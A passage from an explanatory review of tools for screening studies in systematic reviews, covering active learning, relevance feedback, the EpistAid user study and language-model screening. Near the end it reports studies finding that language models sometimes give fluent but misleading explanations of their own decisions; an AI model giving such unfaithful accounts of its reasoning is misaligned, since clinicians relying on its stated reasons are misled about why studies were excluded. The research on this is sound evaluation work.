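Abstrackr works in much the same way but has a third button, "borderline". The reviewer can also tag individual words as signs of relevance or irrelevance, as *Technology-assisted title and abstract screening for systematic reviews* describes. *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening* calls this combination of labels and other information "dual supervision". Tagging words gives the clinician some control that she wouldn't have by marking studies alone, since she can tag "rats" as a sign of irrelevance without first rejecting a series of rat studies. She can also turn the ranking off and read in random order, according to *The semi-automation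 of title and abstract screening*.

### Which record to show next

Suppose three unread records have estimated probabilities of relevance of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.03. Certainty sampling shows the clinician the record most likely to be relevant, which is the first, while uncertainty sampling shows the one whose relevance is most uncertain, which is the second. Marking that uncertain record will help the program most in locating the boundary between relevant and irrelevant studies. Certainty sampling therefore finds relevant studies early, but uncertainty sampling, at least in principle, produces a better classifier from the same number of marks.

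For most reviews, it makes more sense to show the records most likely to be relevant first. The clinician has to read every relevant record anyway, so she loses nothing by starting with those. Van de Schoot and colleagues likewise say that the product of screening is a set of records and that the model is only a means to it. Uncertainty sampling is worth the extra reading if the classifier will later reject records that nobody has read, since its accuracy then determines which studies the review misses.

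Medical researchers have used both uncertainty sampling and showing the records most likely to be relevant first. In *Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews*, Yu, Kraft and Menzies (2016) trace uncertainty sampling to work by Wallace in 2010, and report that Miwa found the second method better for clinical screening in 2014. ASReview uses the second method by default, but also offers a mixture in which 5% of the records are random or uncertain.

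Yu and colleagues also describe a disagreement about when training should begin. A "patient" program shows random records until the reviewer has found several relevant ones, five in their experiments. A "hasty" program starts training after the first. In the earlier example of 50 relevant records among 5,000, a reviewer reading at random would need to read about 100 records on average to find one relevant record and about 490 to find five. Few clinicians would accept the patient version, but the hasty version bases its early search on a single relevant record.

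Many of the performance figures for these tools date from before 2025 and describe older models, but the newer evidence still favours active learning. In *Large-scale simulation study of active learning models for systematic reviews*, Teijema, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 29,000 simulations with up to 92 combinations of text features and classifiers. Active learning beat random reading in every scenario, although the size of the gain varied. *Simulation based active learning for systematic reviews* (2025) covers 60 studies, all of which recommend active learning.

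That unanimity is not very impressive, because random reading is easy to beat. A simulation also replays the decisions of a finished review, so it doesn't capture how a clinician hesitates and changes her mind while she is still working out what her criteria mean.

More elaborate language processing doesn't necessarily help. Abdelkader, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated ASReview on papers about research methods. A model that represents the meaning of whole sentences found relevant papers about as quickly as simpler word-based models until it had found 99.5% of them. But with that model, the reviewer had to screen over 65% of the collection to find the last ones.

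### Steering with words

With a language model, the clinician can state a reason directly. An instruction such as "Exclude case reports" applies to every record at once, and she doesn't have to reject any surgical trials to convey it.

*TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser extension that offers both kinds of control. For language-model screening, the clinician pastes in her protocol, and the model turns it into a prompt she can edit. The model then gives each record a probability of inclusion, with reasons and the passages it relied on. She sets the cut-off with a slider, which previews how many records each setting would include or exclude. The extension logs each run's prompt, criteria and cut-off, and whether its decisions are in use. In active-learning mode, she marks records as she would in ASReview, though the extension reproduces ASReview's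 older classifier.

| | Marking, relevance feedback | Marking, active learning | Rewriting criteria for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clinician can change | Which records count as examples | The same; in Abstrackr, also the weight of chosen words | The rule itself, the cut-off and any examples |
| When the effect shows | At the next query | Usually within a record or two | After a new run over the records; at once for the cut-off |
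| Whether she can undo it | Only partly, if the old query carries the mistake forward | Yes, by changing the label, though she can't recover the time spent reading in a poor order | Yes, if the tool keeps the earlier run; a fresh run of the old prompt may give different answers |

Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026) report in *AISysRev* that their tool screens 100 to 300 papers a minute, so a new run on 5,000 records would take 17 to 50 minutes. Comparing the two runs to see which other decisions changed is harder. In active learning, a single mark usually changes much less, particularly after the first few hundred marks.

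In AISysRev, the user can add papers she has already judged to the prompt as examples. Borderline papers are probably the most useful ones to add, based on a small trial by Huotala and colleagues. They had models screen 137 software engineering papers for a review of time pressure, with no examples in the prompt. The models handled the 113 clear cases well but often misjudged the 24 borderline ones, for instance by including papers that mentioned time pressure only as background. The trial didn't test whether adding borderline examples helps, however, and a medical review may have different borderline cases.

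Kataoka and colleagues tested their prompts on five sets of records from sepsis guidelines, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. Recall was 94–100%, and the model missed four relevant records among the 16,645 it screened. Precision was only 2–15%, partly because the prompt instructed the model to include a record when in doubt. These are the developers' own figures, from one area of medicine. They also tried nine other models on a separate set of records about depression. None had higher recall than their chosen model, and the most recent ones tended to have higher precision but lower recall. A clinician who switches to a newer model may therefore miss more studies even if her criteria stay the same.

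### A poor start

If the seed review only partly matches the question, the first query contains the wrong words. A clinician who wants studies of heparin in pregnancy but starts from a review of heparin after hip surgery will mostly see surgical trials. With nothing to accept, she can only give Rocchio's formula examples of what to avoid. A first screen or two with no relevant records is a good reason to choose another seed. Donoso-Guzmán and Parra suspect that users sometimes work around this problem by accepting a barely relevant record until something better appears. This is sensible, but the clinician has to remember to change the mark afterwards.

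Active learning also depends on its first examples. *Comparing the performance of narrow vs. broad search strategies* ran each ASReview simulation ten times because different starting articles gave different results. *Autodiscover* (2026) presents a tool designed for the early stage, when it has few relevant examples to learn from.

After screening a few hundred records, a clinician who knows roughly how many relevant ones to expect can check whether the ranking is better than chance. Yu and colleagues tested Abstrackr, Rayyan and EPPI-Reviewer on 8,911 software engineering papers, 104 of them relevant. After 1,000 papers, each tool had found 10 to 15 relevant ones, and random reading would have found about 12. Those versions are long out of date, and Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tools were using active learning.

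### Drift towards more of the same

A program that always shows the records it ranks most likely to be relevant learns mostly from studies like those it has already found. If the first relevant records all use the word "heparin", the program may rank a record that mentions only "enoxaparin", a type of heparin, at the bottom. The clinician then never marks that record, so the program doesn't get the example that would correct the ranking.

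In *Improving Active Learning in Systematic Reviews*, Singh, Thomas and Shawe-Taylor (2018) identified this bias and tried to counter it. Their program sorts the collection's vocabulary into 300 topics and gives each record a novelty score, which is high when the record's topics differ from those of the records already marked. It then ranks records by novelty multiplied by the estimated probability of relevance. A record with relevance 0.6 and novelty 0.5 scores 0.30, so it ranks above one with relevance 0.9 and novelty 0.2, which scores 0.18. Once the marked records cover 150 topics, the program goes back to ranking by relevance alone.

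In simulations of 12 reviews, seven of them clinical, the program explored at first, then improved and overtook ordinary active learning by the end of screening. A clinician would therefore have to accept a slower start, which may look like failure if she judges the tool by its early finds.

The warning sign is that the accepted studies are all alike, for example in drug name or type of hospital, and then a relevant record with different vocabulary turns up far down the list. ASReview's option to include 5% random records offers little protection. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the 50 random records in the first 1,000 would contain an average of 0.5 relevant studies. Searching the collection for other drug names and marking the results is probably more effective, and ASReview lets the clinician do this at any point in the review.

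### Labels that disagree

Several experts have been able to train one shared model since version 2 of ASReview, according to Utrecht University's *ASReview LAB*. This saves time, but the model is also trained on their disagreements. In Rocchio's formula, for example, if two reviewers mark the same records in opposite ways, the relevant and irrelevant means are identical. With β = γ, they cancel out and the query doesn't change.

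Harmsen and colleagues simulated ASReview on 14 guideline questions and measured how much screening it saved by the time it had found 95% of the relevant records. The average saving was 50% with the labels clinicians had given the titles and abstracts, 69% after an experienced methodologist had reassessed those labels, and 75% with the final decisions on the full texts. They conclude that the tool works better with more accurate labels. Part of the gain may instead arise because each stage leaves fewer relevant studies to find, and those that remain are probably more alike.

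Cochrane advises the clinician to let doubtful abstracts through, but each one she marks relevant also teaches the program to look for more like it. ASReview recommends taking time over such records, consulting others and reading the full text before marking them. Abstrackr's "borderline" button at least lets her record the doubt.

Teams can also compare their decisions before they start. For *The AI risk repository*, a review outside medicine, two people first screened the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21. This is good practice, but the sample was too small to show much. If 3% of records are relevant, about half of all such samples contain no relevant record, so the reviewers can only check whether they agree on what to exclude. A few abstracts chosen because they are difficult would be more informative.

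Some teams clean up the labels after screening. In *Screenathon 2.0*, experts from 27 partners in a European project screened 5,842 papers in two days using adaptive machine learning. The organisers then filtered out unreliable labels and checked some of the full texts. Filtering can improve the final list, but by then any unreliable labels have already affected which papers people saw first.

### Criteria that change midway

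If the clinician decides after screening 800 records to include trials in women having a caesarean section, her earlier rejections of those trials become wrong but still push similar records down the list. ASReview can't detect that the rule has changed. Two similar studies with opposite labels, one marked early and one late, are a sign of this problem.

She has to find the affected records and change their labels before continuing. This is much easier if she noted her reason for each exclusion, because she can then look up every record she rejected for "surgery" instead of rereading all 800. Rerunning a language model updates only the model's decisions, so she would still have to revisit her own.

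Criteria can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. For *SciLitBench* (2026), a collection of records for testing screening tools, the team labelled a random subset again after 8 to 12 weeks to check its earlier decisions. A clinician could do this on a smaller scale by marking 30 of her early records again, including some she accepted, without looking at her first answers. If several labels change, she should review the other early ones before relying on the ranking.

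## A user test with medical students and professors

In 2018, Donoso-Guzmán and Parra published an early test of how people screen studies when they steer the search themselves. They evaluated EpistAid first with a simulated expert, then with 19 final-year medical students and 3 professors.

### Why they wanted clinicians in control

Donoso-Guzmán and Parra would have preferred to automate the search, but they kept a physician in charge because classifiers still made too many mistakes and they thought physicians had to be able to trust the results. They cite seven studies, on tasks such as choosing music or conference talks, as evidence that giving users control increases transparency and trust, which makes users more satisfied.

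In *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) gave 267 Facebook users music recommendations based on what their friends liked. Some participants could first change how much weight the program gave to each friend, or to each band they themselves liked, while others could change nothing. Participants then saw either a plain list of recommendations or a diagram linking each recommendation to the friends behind it. Both the controls and the diagram made the program easier to understand. People who understood it better felt more in control, thought more highly of the recommendations and were more satisfied.

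The recommendations hardly improved. Average ratings out of 5 were 3.27 without control, 3.15 for people who adjusted the bands and 3.38 for those who adjusted the friends. Knijnenburg and colleagues asked how trusting people were in general but didn't measure their trust in the program, so the experiment supports the claim about satisfaction but doesn't test the one about trust. People who used the controls also spent 11 to 23 seconds less looking at the results. A clinician who put effort into steering a search might likewise check its results less carefully, though the experiment didn't test this.

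In an earlier study of control, *User-controllable Personalization*, Parra and Brusilovsky compared a fixed list of conference talks with an interface that let 40 people adjust the mix of recommendation methods. Thirty-six preferred the adjustable version, and the other four liked both. The adjustable version also ranked relevant talks somewhat higher. People who used it after the fixed list were more confident that they had missed no relevant talks, but the investigators scored the order of the talks, not how many relevant ones people missed.

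Parra and Brusilovsky also describe less favourable results from another of the seven studies, a music study by Hijikata and colleagues. More control did not always increase satisfaction, and only people with a strong interest in music seemed to benefit consistently.

Newer research still mostly favours control. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), film fans averaged 5.7 for satisfaction when they could steer recommendations in their own words as well as with filters, and 4.9 with filters alone. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants said that transparency alone did not earn their trust, and one warned that a platform that promises control must also perform well.

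*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) reports solid evidence that giving users control raises their satisfaction even when it makes recommendations less accurate. That may be a fair trade for someone choosing a film, since the aim is to enjoy it, but a clinician can be satisfied with a search that has missed the most important trial. To justify giving clinicians control over screening, researchers have to measure what clinicians find when they have it.

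### The screen

EpistAid places its suggested records in a tray, with the best match on the left. The clinician clicks a record to read its title, abstract, authors, year and study type in a separate panel. She drags it to the left if it is relevant and to the right if it isn't. Donoso-Guzmán and Parra took the idea from the dating app Tinder, although Tinder uses a right swipe for yes. A timeline lists her decisions in order, coloured by label, so she can review them.

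The largest addition to an ordinary screening page is a map. Each record is a point, drawn as a square for a primary study or a circle for a systematic review. Its colour shows whether the user has marked it relevant, marked it irrelevant or left it unmarked. The program reduces each record's word counts to two coordinates, so records with similar vocabulary tend to land close together. If the user draws a box around a group of points, the program highlights those records in the tray, the two piles and the timeline.

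Donoso-Guzmán and Parra reasoned that a record surrounded by relevant ones is probably relevant too. This can help, but the map isn't an independent check on the ranking, since both use the same word counts. A relevant trial with unusual vocabulary may rank low and also appear far from the other relevant records on the map. Reducing a vocabulary of 158,457 words to two dimensions also loses much of the information. The clinician can choose between several reduction methods, and a record's position depends on the method.

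An earlier version gave clinicians more direct control. *EpistAid* (Donoso and Parra, 2016) described clouds of important words in which a click raised or lowered a word's weight, so a clinician could boost "autism" without finding a record to accept. The program could also highlight informative words in an abstract, and it showed its prediction only when the user asked, to avoid biasing her decision. Donoso and Parra had not tested that version with users, and the 2018 paper doesn't describe these features.

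### What a perfect marker could find

In the simulation of 1,067 clinical questions, where the simulated expert made no mistakes, recall reached nearly 40% with Rocchio's formula and nearly 30% with BM25. Recall was higher when the expert marked 30 records per query than when it marked 10 or 20, so Donoso-Guzmán and Parra decided to show 30 at a time in the user study.

Even with perfect marks, the better method found only about 40% of the relevant records. That is far below the 95% usually expected of a screening tool, but EpistAid's task was harder because it searched a whole database. One question in the user study had 112 relevant records, about 0.03% of the database, whereas an average of about 3% of records in ordinary search results are relevant.

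The reference sets may also have lowered the scores. Each set was an Epistemonikos evidence matrix, and any record outside the matrix counted as irrelevant. Donoso and Parra reported in 2016 that only about 400 of some 2,700 public matrices were in their final form. Unless Epistemonikos finished hundreds more before the simulation, many of the 1,067 matrices used were uncorrected first versions. Any irrelevant studies in those matrices counted as relevant, so a search that correctly left them out would have lower recall.

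### How people did

Donoso-Guzmán and Parra gave each participant two of four combinations (Rocchio or BM25, with or without the map) and varied the order. One question was whether echinacea, a flower sold as a remedy, works against the common cold (54 relevant records). The other was the earlier question about heparin in pregnancy (112 relevant records). Participants had up to 30 minutes per session and afterwards rated the system and their own effort.

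| Average per session | BM25, no map | BM25, map | Rocchio, no map | Rocchio, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 24 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Records marked | 108 | 100 | 88 | 116 |
| Recall among the records shown | 66% | 71% | 65% | 77% |
| Precision | 52% | 64% | 73% | 67% |
| Recall against the full reference set | 20% | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 46 | 33 | 18 | 27 |
| "Easy to use" (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
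| "Didn't miss any relevant documents" (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Participants accepted 65–77% of the relevant records that EpistAid showed them, but these made up only 18–23% of all the relevant records. Dividing the second recall figure by the first suggests that EpistAid showed them roughly 30% of the relevant records. Out of every 100, it never showed about 70, and participants accepted about 21 of the rest, so more careful reading could have recovered only about 9 more.

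Those 9 are still a high loss. The volunteers in Gartlehner's trial missed 13% of relevant studies when they worked alone, while EpistAid's users missed 23% to 35% of the relevant studies they were shown. EpistAid's users worked fast, taking 11 to 13 seconds per marked record, compared with an estimate of 54 seconds per abstract cited by Harmsen and colleagues. They also marked only 20 to 26 of the 30 records in a batch on average, so some of the relevant studies they missed may have been records they never judged.

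Donoso-Guzmán and Parra name Rocchio with the map as the best combination. Its recall against the reference set was 23%, compared with 18% for the lowest combination. However, each average has a standard error of 2 to 4 percentage points, and they report no significance test. With groups of 11 or 12 sessions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The map's benefits were also uneven. Two users said it helped them find similar studies or estimate how useful a study might be, and people who had it showed higher recall after the sixth query. But the average session had only four or five queries, and three users reached a ninth. People with the map worked about two and a half minutes longer than those without it when using Rocchio, but almost three minutes less when using BM25.

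### Frustration and ease of use

Only two differences in the ratings were statistically significant. Participants found BM25 more frustrating than Rocchio, with average scores of 39.6 and 22.6 (p = .008, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). They also found the system harder to use with the map, rating its ease of use at 3.7 with the map and 4.5 without it (p = .007). Average ratings of physical and mental effort were higher for BM25 without the map, and the paper's abstract reports this as a finding, but those differences were not significant.

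Neither result is very secure. Donoso-Guzmán and Parra analysed 15 ratings, and a strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value of about .003. They also treated two sessions by the same person as if they came from two people, which can make a result look more or less certain than it is. The reported group sizes add up to 46 sessions, but 22 people with two sessions each would make 44.

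Still, an extra panel could plausibly make a screen harder to use. A richer display isn't necessarily better, so a team choosing a tool could let its clinicians hide the map.

### Recovering from a bad start

In the simulation, BM25 never returned a relevant record for the echinacea question, so its recall was zero. But people using BM25 on the same question found relevant studies, and those who made six or more queries caught up with Rocchio users.

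The likely reason is that people used the workaround of accepting barely relevant records. The simulated expert could only reject them, and rejecting a record barely changes a BM25 query. Accepting such a record counts as an error against the reference set, which may partly explain why precision was lowest, at 52%, among people using BM25 without the map. A better first query could also explain the difference if participants chose their own seed reviews.

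The user results also differed from the simulation on the heparin question. Simulated Rocchio found about twice as many relevant records as simulated BM25, but people using BM25 ended with higher recall than those using Rocchio, especially after seven or more queries. Across both questions, Rocchio led by about 10 percentage points in the larger simulation and about 3 in the user study.

This is the study's best evidence for keeping a person in the loop. It also suggests that simulations can underestimate a tool when the search starts badly, because a simulated expert cannot improvise. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two questions and the late gains with BM25 depend on the few people who continued past the sixth query.

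### Finding studies quickly and stopping early

Many Rocchio users reached their highest recall within five minutes, while BM25 users needed at least 10 to 15. Rocchio users also stopped sooner, after about 20 minutes on average, compared with 23 for BM25 users. Some of the BM25 users who carried on reached a recall close to 40%, well above the average for any of the four combinations.

Donoso-Guzmán and Parra think Rocchio users were satisfied with what they had and stopped exploring. The users may also have stopped because the program had few new relevant records to show them, as the early plateau in the simulation suggests. Quitting is reasonable after several batches without a relevant record. Either way, good results ran out while most of the relevant studies were still missing, so a clinician who took an empty batch as a sign that the search was complete would have been wrong.

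### Confidence and completeness

Participants also rated the statement that the system "didn't miss any relevant documents". Donoso-Guzmán and Parra don't compare these ratings with recall, but their figures allow the comparison. People who used Rocchio without the map found only 21% of the relevant records, yet their average rating was 4.0 out of 5. Those who used BM25, also without the map, found 20% and gave an average of 2.7.

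The four groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so they don't show that Rocchio made people overconfident. Still, a rating of 4.0 is high for a recall of 21%. Participants couldn't see the records that EpistAid hadn't shown them, and those who judged it by what was on the screen had seen mostly good suggestions. The same group also gave the highest agreement of the four, 4.4, to the statement that they understood why the program recommended its documents. That difference wasn't significant either, but a user can feel she understands a tool and still have little idea how much it has missed.

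### Experience

The participants' backgrounds seem to have mattered more than the version they used. Those who had made at least two evidence matrices averaged 23% recall, compared with 13% for those who had made one or none (p < .01). That 10-point gap is twice the largest gap between any two of the four versions. People who strongly agreed that they could read research in English also did significantly better, which matters for a Chilean team screening mostly English abstracts.

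Donoso-Guzmán and Parra couldn't assign experience at random, and only 6 of the 22 participants had made fewer than two matrices. Experienced participants may also have known more medicine or been more patient. Even so, a department introducing a screening tool would probably benefit from putting some effort into training its users.

### No group without control

In every condition, EpistAid rewrote the query based on the participants' marks. Nobody screened by hand or used a version that ignored the marks, so the study can compare two algorithms and two interfaces, but it cannot show that control over the search made screening more complete. A version that kept offering the next 30 matches to the first query, regardless of the user's marks, would have been a useful comparison.

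The 20-minute sessions cannot be compared with the two to six months that physicians need to finish a matrix, because participants had found only about a fifth of the studies when they stopped. Of the 22 participants, 21 had made at least one matrix, but 19 had never written a systematic review. Experienced reviewers with several days and a duty to be thorough might behave quite differently.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or further evaluation under the name EpistAid, although a later study on Epistemonikos tested whether highlighted words help people screen. Donoso-Guzmán and Parra left explaining why the program recommends a document to future research. The version they tested let clinicians steer, but it gave them little beyond the map and the order of the suggestions to help them judge why a record had appeared.

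## Judging whether the system's explanations help

Many newer tools go further than EpistAid's map by attaching an explanation to each suggestion. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, describe three common formats: visual, numerical and verbal. In screening, these are usually highlighted words, a predicted probability and a written reason.

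### One decision explained in three ways

Suppose a review asks whether low-molecular-weight heparin is safe during pregnancy, and a tool excludes the following invented abstract. The tool highlights the words in bold.

> We compared enoxaparin with no treatment in 212 women who had previously had a **blood clot** after **surgery**. Treatment began at the first antenatal visit and ended at delivery. Major **bleeding** occurred in five treated women and four controls.

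| Explanation | What the screener sees |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "Blood clot", "surgery" and "bleeding" stand out in the abstract |
| Predicted probability | 0.10 that the record is relevant |
| Written reason | "Exclude. Criterion: participants must be pregnant. The abstract describes surgical patients ('a blood clot after surgery')." |

The exclusion is wrong because "antenatal" and "delivery" show that the women were pregnant and had had the surgery earlier. The written reason is the easiest of the three to check because it names a criterion and quotes its evidence. But the quotation is genuine, so a safeguard like ReviewPilot's, which flags quotations it cannot find in the record, would not catch the mistake.

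The highlighting comes from a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language tools. A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list by mixing in information from other words. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each word contributes. The network calculates several sets of weights in parallel. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, averaged the sets from the network's last layer to get one weight per word, and the display emphasised the words with the largest weights.

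Two tools can show the same probability after very different calculations. A trained classifier calculates a score for each label and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. If "relevant" scores 0 and "irrelevant" scores 2.2, the probability of relevance is *e*⁰ / (*e*⁰ + *e*²·²), or 0.10. A large language model can also write "0.10" in its answer the same way it writes any other text.

*From Toil to Thought* (Ye, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) describes Arc, an experimental review tool that uses a language model to label papers and explain the labels. The reviewer enters a criterion and its possible labels, then labels about three papers and explains each choice. Arc sends all this to the model with the next paper's title and abstract, and instructs it to choose a label and justify it with specific phrases. The procedure does not check whether the justification matches the calculation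 that produced the label.

### Faithful, liked or useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually drove the decision. Whether the clinician likes it and whether it helps her catch errors are separate questions. If "surgery" drove the exclusion above, the highlighting is faithful and could expose the mistake, even if she finds the colours irritating. A fluent reason may please her but have little to do with how the model reached its decision. Even an unfaithful reason can be useful if it quotes a passage she overlooked.

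Favourable ratings are weak evidence that an explanation improves screening. In a pilot study in *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025), three expert reviewers rated 99% of the written explanations for included passages as clear or highly clear, and 95% of those for excluded passages. Their average time per article fell from 20 minutes to less than one. Neither result shows whether they would have noticed a wrong explanation, and reviewers would also work faster if they had stopped checking. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues examined 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) and wrote that the practical value of such explanations still needs to be proven.

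### Do highlighted words show what drove the decision?

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not reflect a model's reasoning, partly because very different weights can lead to the same prediction. In a much simplified example, suppose "clot" and "surgery" each have a value of −2 and "antenatal" has a value of +3, where negative values count against inclusion. The network takes a weighted average of these values. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give −1.0, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The screener would see "clot" highlighted most strongly in the first case and "surgery" in the second, although the decision is the same. The weights also have no sign, so she can't tell from the highlighting that "antenatal" counted in favour of inclusion.

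Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that attention weights can still be useful explanations under certain conditions. A prediction may have more than one valid explanation, so finding other weights that would give the same result doesn't prove that the network's own weights are uninformative. Much of the dispute depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Attention weights may give a rough idea of which words the network used, but a clinician who wants to know why the network excluded a record needs more than that. Carvallo and colleagues find no consensus and cite later work that attributes more of the result to other parts of the network.

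A clinician can test a highlight by deleting the words and running the tool again. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.60 without "after surgery", those words mattered. If it hardly changes, the highlight may be misleading, or the record may have another reason for exclusion. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when several factors are each enough to produce a decision, removing just one doesn't change it. For example, a case report about mice stays excluded if she deletes only "case report" or only "mice".

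Simpler models avoid much of this problem. If a classifier just adds up a weight for each word, the program can show exactly how much each word contributed and in which direction.

### Do written reasons show it?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model can give a coherent but misleading explanation of its decision, and that asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. If a team tests a tool without written explanations and then turns them on, the tool may therefore exclude different studies than it did in testing.

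Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other decisions. A model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The investigators calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

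gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the observers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decided. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of explanations (7.7% for GPT-5.2) were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained its answer to stay on course by a principle of not taking active measures, but its answer changed to swerving when the investigators swapped the pedestrians' sexes.

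These percentages may not apply to screening, because the cases were mostly short profiles built from a few fixed details, the observers were programs, and newer models have appeared since. A clinician can still use the method. After reading the reason for one exclusion, she can predict what the tool will do with a similar record and then check. If it excludes one trial because the women had undergone surgery but includes another in which the women had the same history, she should be wary of its reasons.

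### What five doctors thought of highlighted words

The study by Carvallo and colleagues comes closest to a clinician's own work. Its co-authors include Parra and Donoso, who built EpistAid, and Rada from Epistemonikos. Five medical experts from different specialties each labelled 200 articles in Epistemonikos by study type, such as systematic review, randomised trial or non-randomised study. A browser extension showed them the label predicted by XLNet, a Transformer, and its probability. It presented the abstract in one of four ways: as plain text, with shaded backgrounds behind important words, with those words in darker text, or with a bar under each word.

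After each article, the expert rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the probability and the highlighted words were. In a second phase, the experts could choose a display or turn the highlighting off.

Participants didn't find the highlighted words very helpful, with average ratings peaking at around 3 out of 5. For systematic reviews, shaded backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. For randomised trials, darker text averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62. Participants found the probability more helpful, rating it above 4 on average for every study type, and the choice of display made no significant difference to that rating.

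The low ratings for bars are surprising because people judge lengths more precisely than shades. Perhaps that precision is of little use here, since a screener wants to spot the few words that matter and doesn't need to know whether a weight is 0.12 or 0.15.

| Average rating (0 to 100) | Plain text | Shaded background | Darker text | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
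| Effort | 49.7 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |
| Own performance | 61.6 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 59.1 |

The experts reported the least mental demand and effort with shading, but they were least frustrated with plain text and thought they performed best with it. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this was because the experts were used to the normal Epistemonikos page. There were only five experts and their ratings varied widely, so one person's tastes could account for much of the pattern.

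The study measured how helpful the explanations seemed to the experts, but did not report whether they labelled articles more accurately with any of the displays. The experts also had few errors to catch. The classifier's average precision and recall were both 97% in a separate test, so an expert who accepted every label might have made only about six mistakes in 200 articles. When errors are that rare, a high probability is a useful cue to accept the label. Precision was lower for randomised trials, at 83%, so about one in six articles with that label was something else. Ordinary screening is harder than sorting by study type, so experts might rate the explanations differently there.

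### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, measured accuracy, but with films rather than medical studies. They showed 200 crowd workers summaries of films that a classifier had assigned to two or three genres, and asked whether each film belonged to all of them. Each person judged ten films in each of four displays: the summary alone, with probabilities, with highlighted sentences, and with both. Participants did not know that the classifier was wrong about five of the ten films in each display.

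| | Summary alone | Probabilities | Highlighted sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 57.7% | 57.7% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Agreed with the classifier | 73.3% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Correct suggestions accepted | 81.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |

Highlighted sentences sometimes showed why the classifier had made a mistake. For one film wrongly labelled as crime, the most influential sentence described an insurance agent, and the word "agent" had probably caused the error. Highlighting alone did not improve people's accuracy significantly over the plain summary, but highlighting and probabilities together did. People took about 45 seconds per film with every display, so the added information did not slow them down.

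The improvement was small. Even with both features, about 40% of the films people accepted were wrong. The figures in the table imply that people accepted about 59% of the classifier's wrong suggestions, compared with 66% when they saw only the summary. Probabilities alone made no difference to accuracy, although Qu and colleagues describe them as well calibrated. The doctors in Epistemonikos found the probability much more helpful than the highlighted words, so the explanation a clinician prefers may not be the one that best helps her catch errors.

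These results apply only partly to screening. All the errors in the experiment were wrong inclusions, like the irrelevant records a screening tool passes on, which mostly waste a clinician's time. Qu and colleagues did not show people any films that the classifier had wrongly left out, so they did not test whether highlighting would help someone notice a relevant study that the tool had wrongly excluded. It might even do harm, since in the heparin example it draws the eye to "surgery" and away from "antenatal". Clinicians also know their subject better than crowd workers know film genres, but they would see far fewer errors than the experiment's one in every two suggestions, which could make them less watchful.

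There is less evidence on written reasons. Ye and colleagues recruited eight computing researchers to test Arc, but only four did the screening task. Each applied one criterion to 15 papers using Arc and to another 15 using a spreadsheet and publishers' websites. Screening by hand took almost 11 minutes. With Arc, the model took about 2 minutes and the person then spent about 7 minutes checking its labels. People working by hand classified 75% of the papers correctly, compared with 95% for the model alone.

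Ye and colleagues do not report accuracy after people had checked the model's work, so the study can't show whether the reasons helped them catch errors. At 95% accuracy, the model would have made only about three mistakes across all four participants. Nobody used a version of Arc without written reasons, and at least some of the time saved came from having every abstract on one page. All four checked the suggestions thoroughly, and one noticed a correct label with a reason an expert would not have given. That is encouraging, but checking 15 papers in front of investigators is much easier than staying alert through thousands. All eight participants rated how comfortable they felt relying on the whole system's results, and the average was 4.75 out of 7, the same as for their ordinary tools.

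More direct evidence comes from cases in which people and models disagreed. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that, in a review of time pressure in software teams, both human reviewers missed a relevant study that both models had included. In another case, reviewers changed an exclusion after seeing that a model had picked up contextual clues in the abstract. These are individual cases from outside medicine, so they can't show how often a written reason helps or how often it leads someone to abandon a correct decision. They do suggest that it is sensible for the clinician to make her own decision first and read the model's reason when the two disagree.

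### When a probability misleads

A probability is well calibrated if it matches how often the records with that score are relevant. For example, one in ten records with a score of about 0.1 should be relevant. The clinician can check this by reading the records that scored between 0.05 and 0.15, without looking at the scores, and counting the relevant ones.

Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 records in the earlier example fall in that range, and that the whole collection contains 50 relevant studies.

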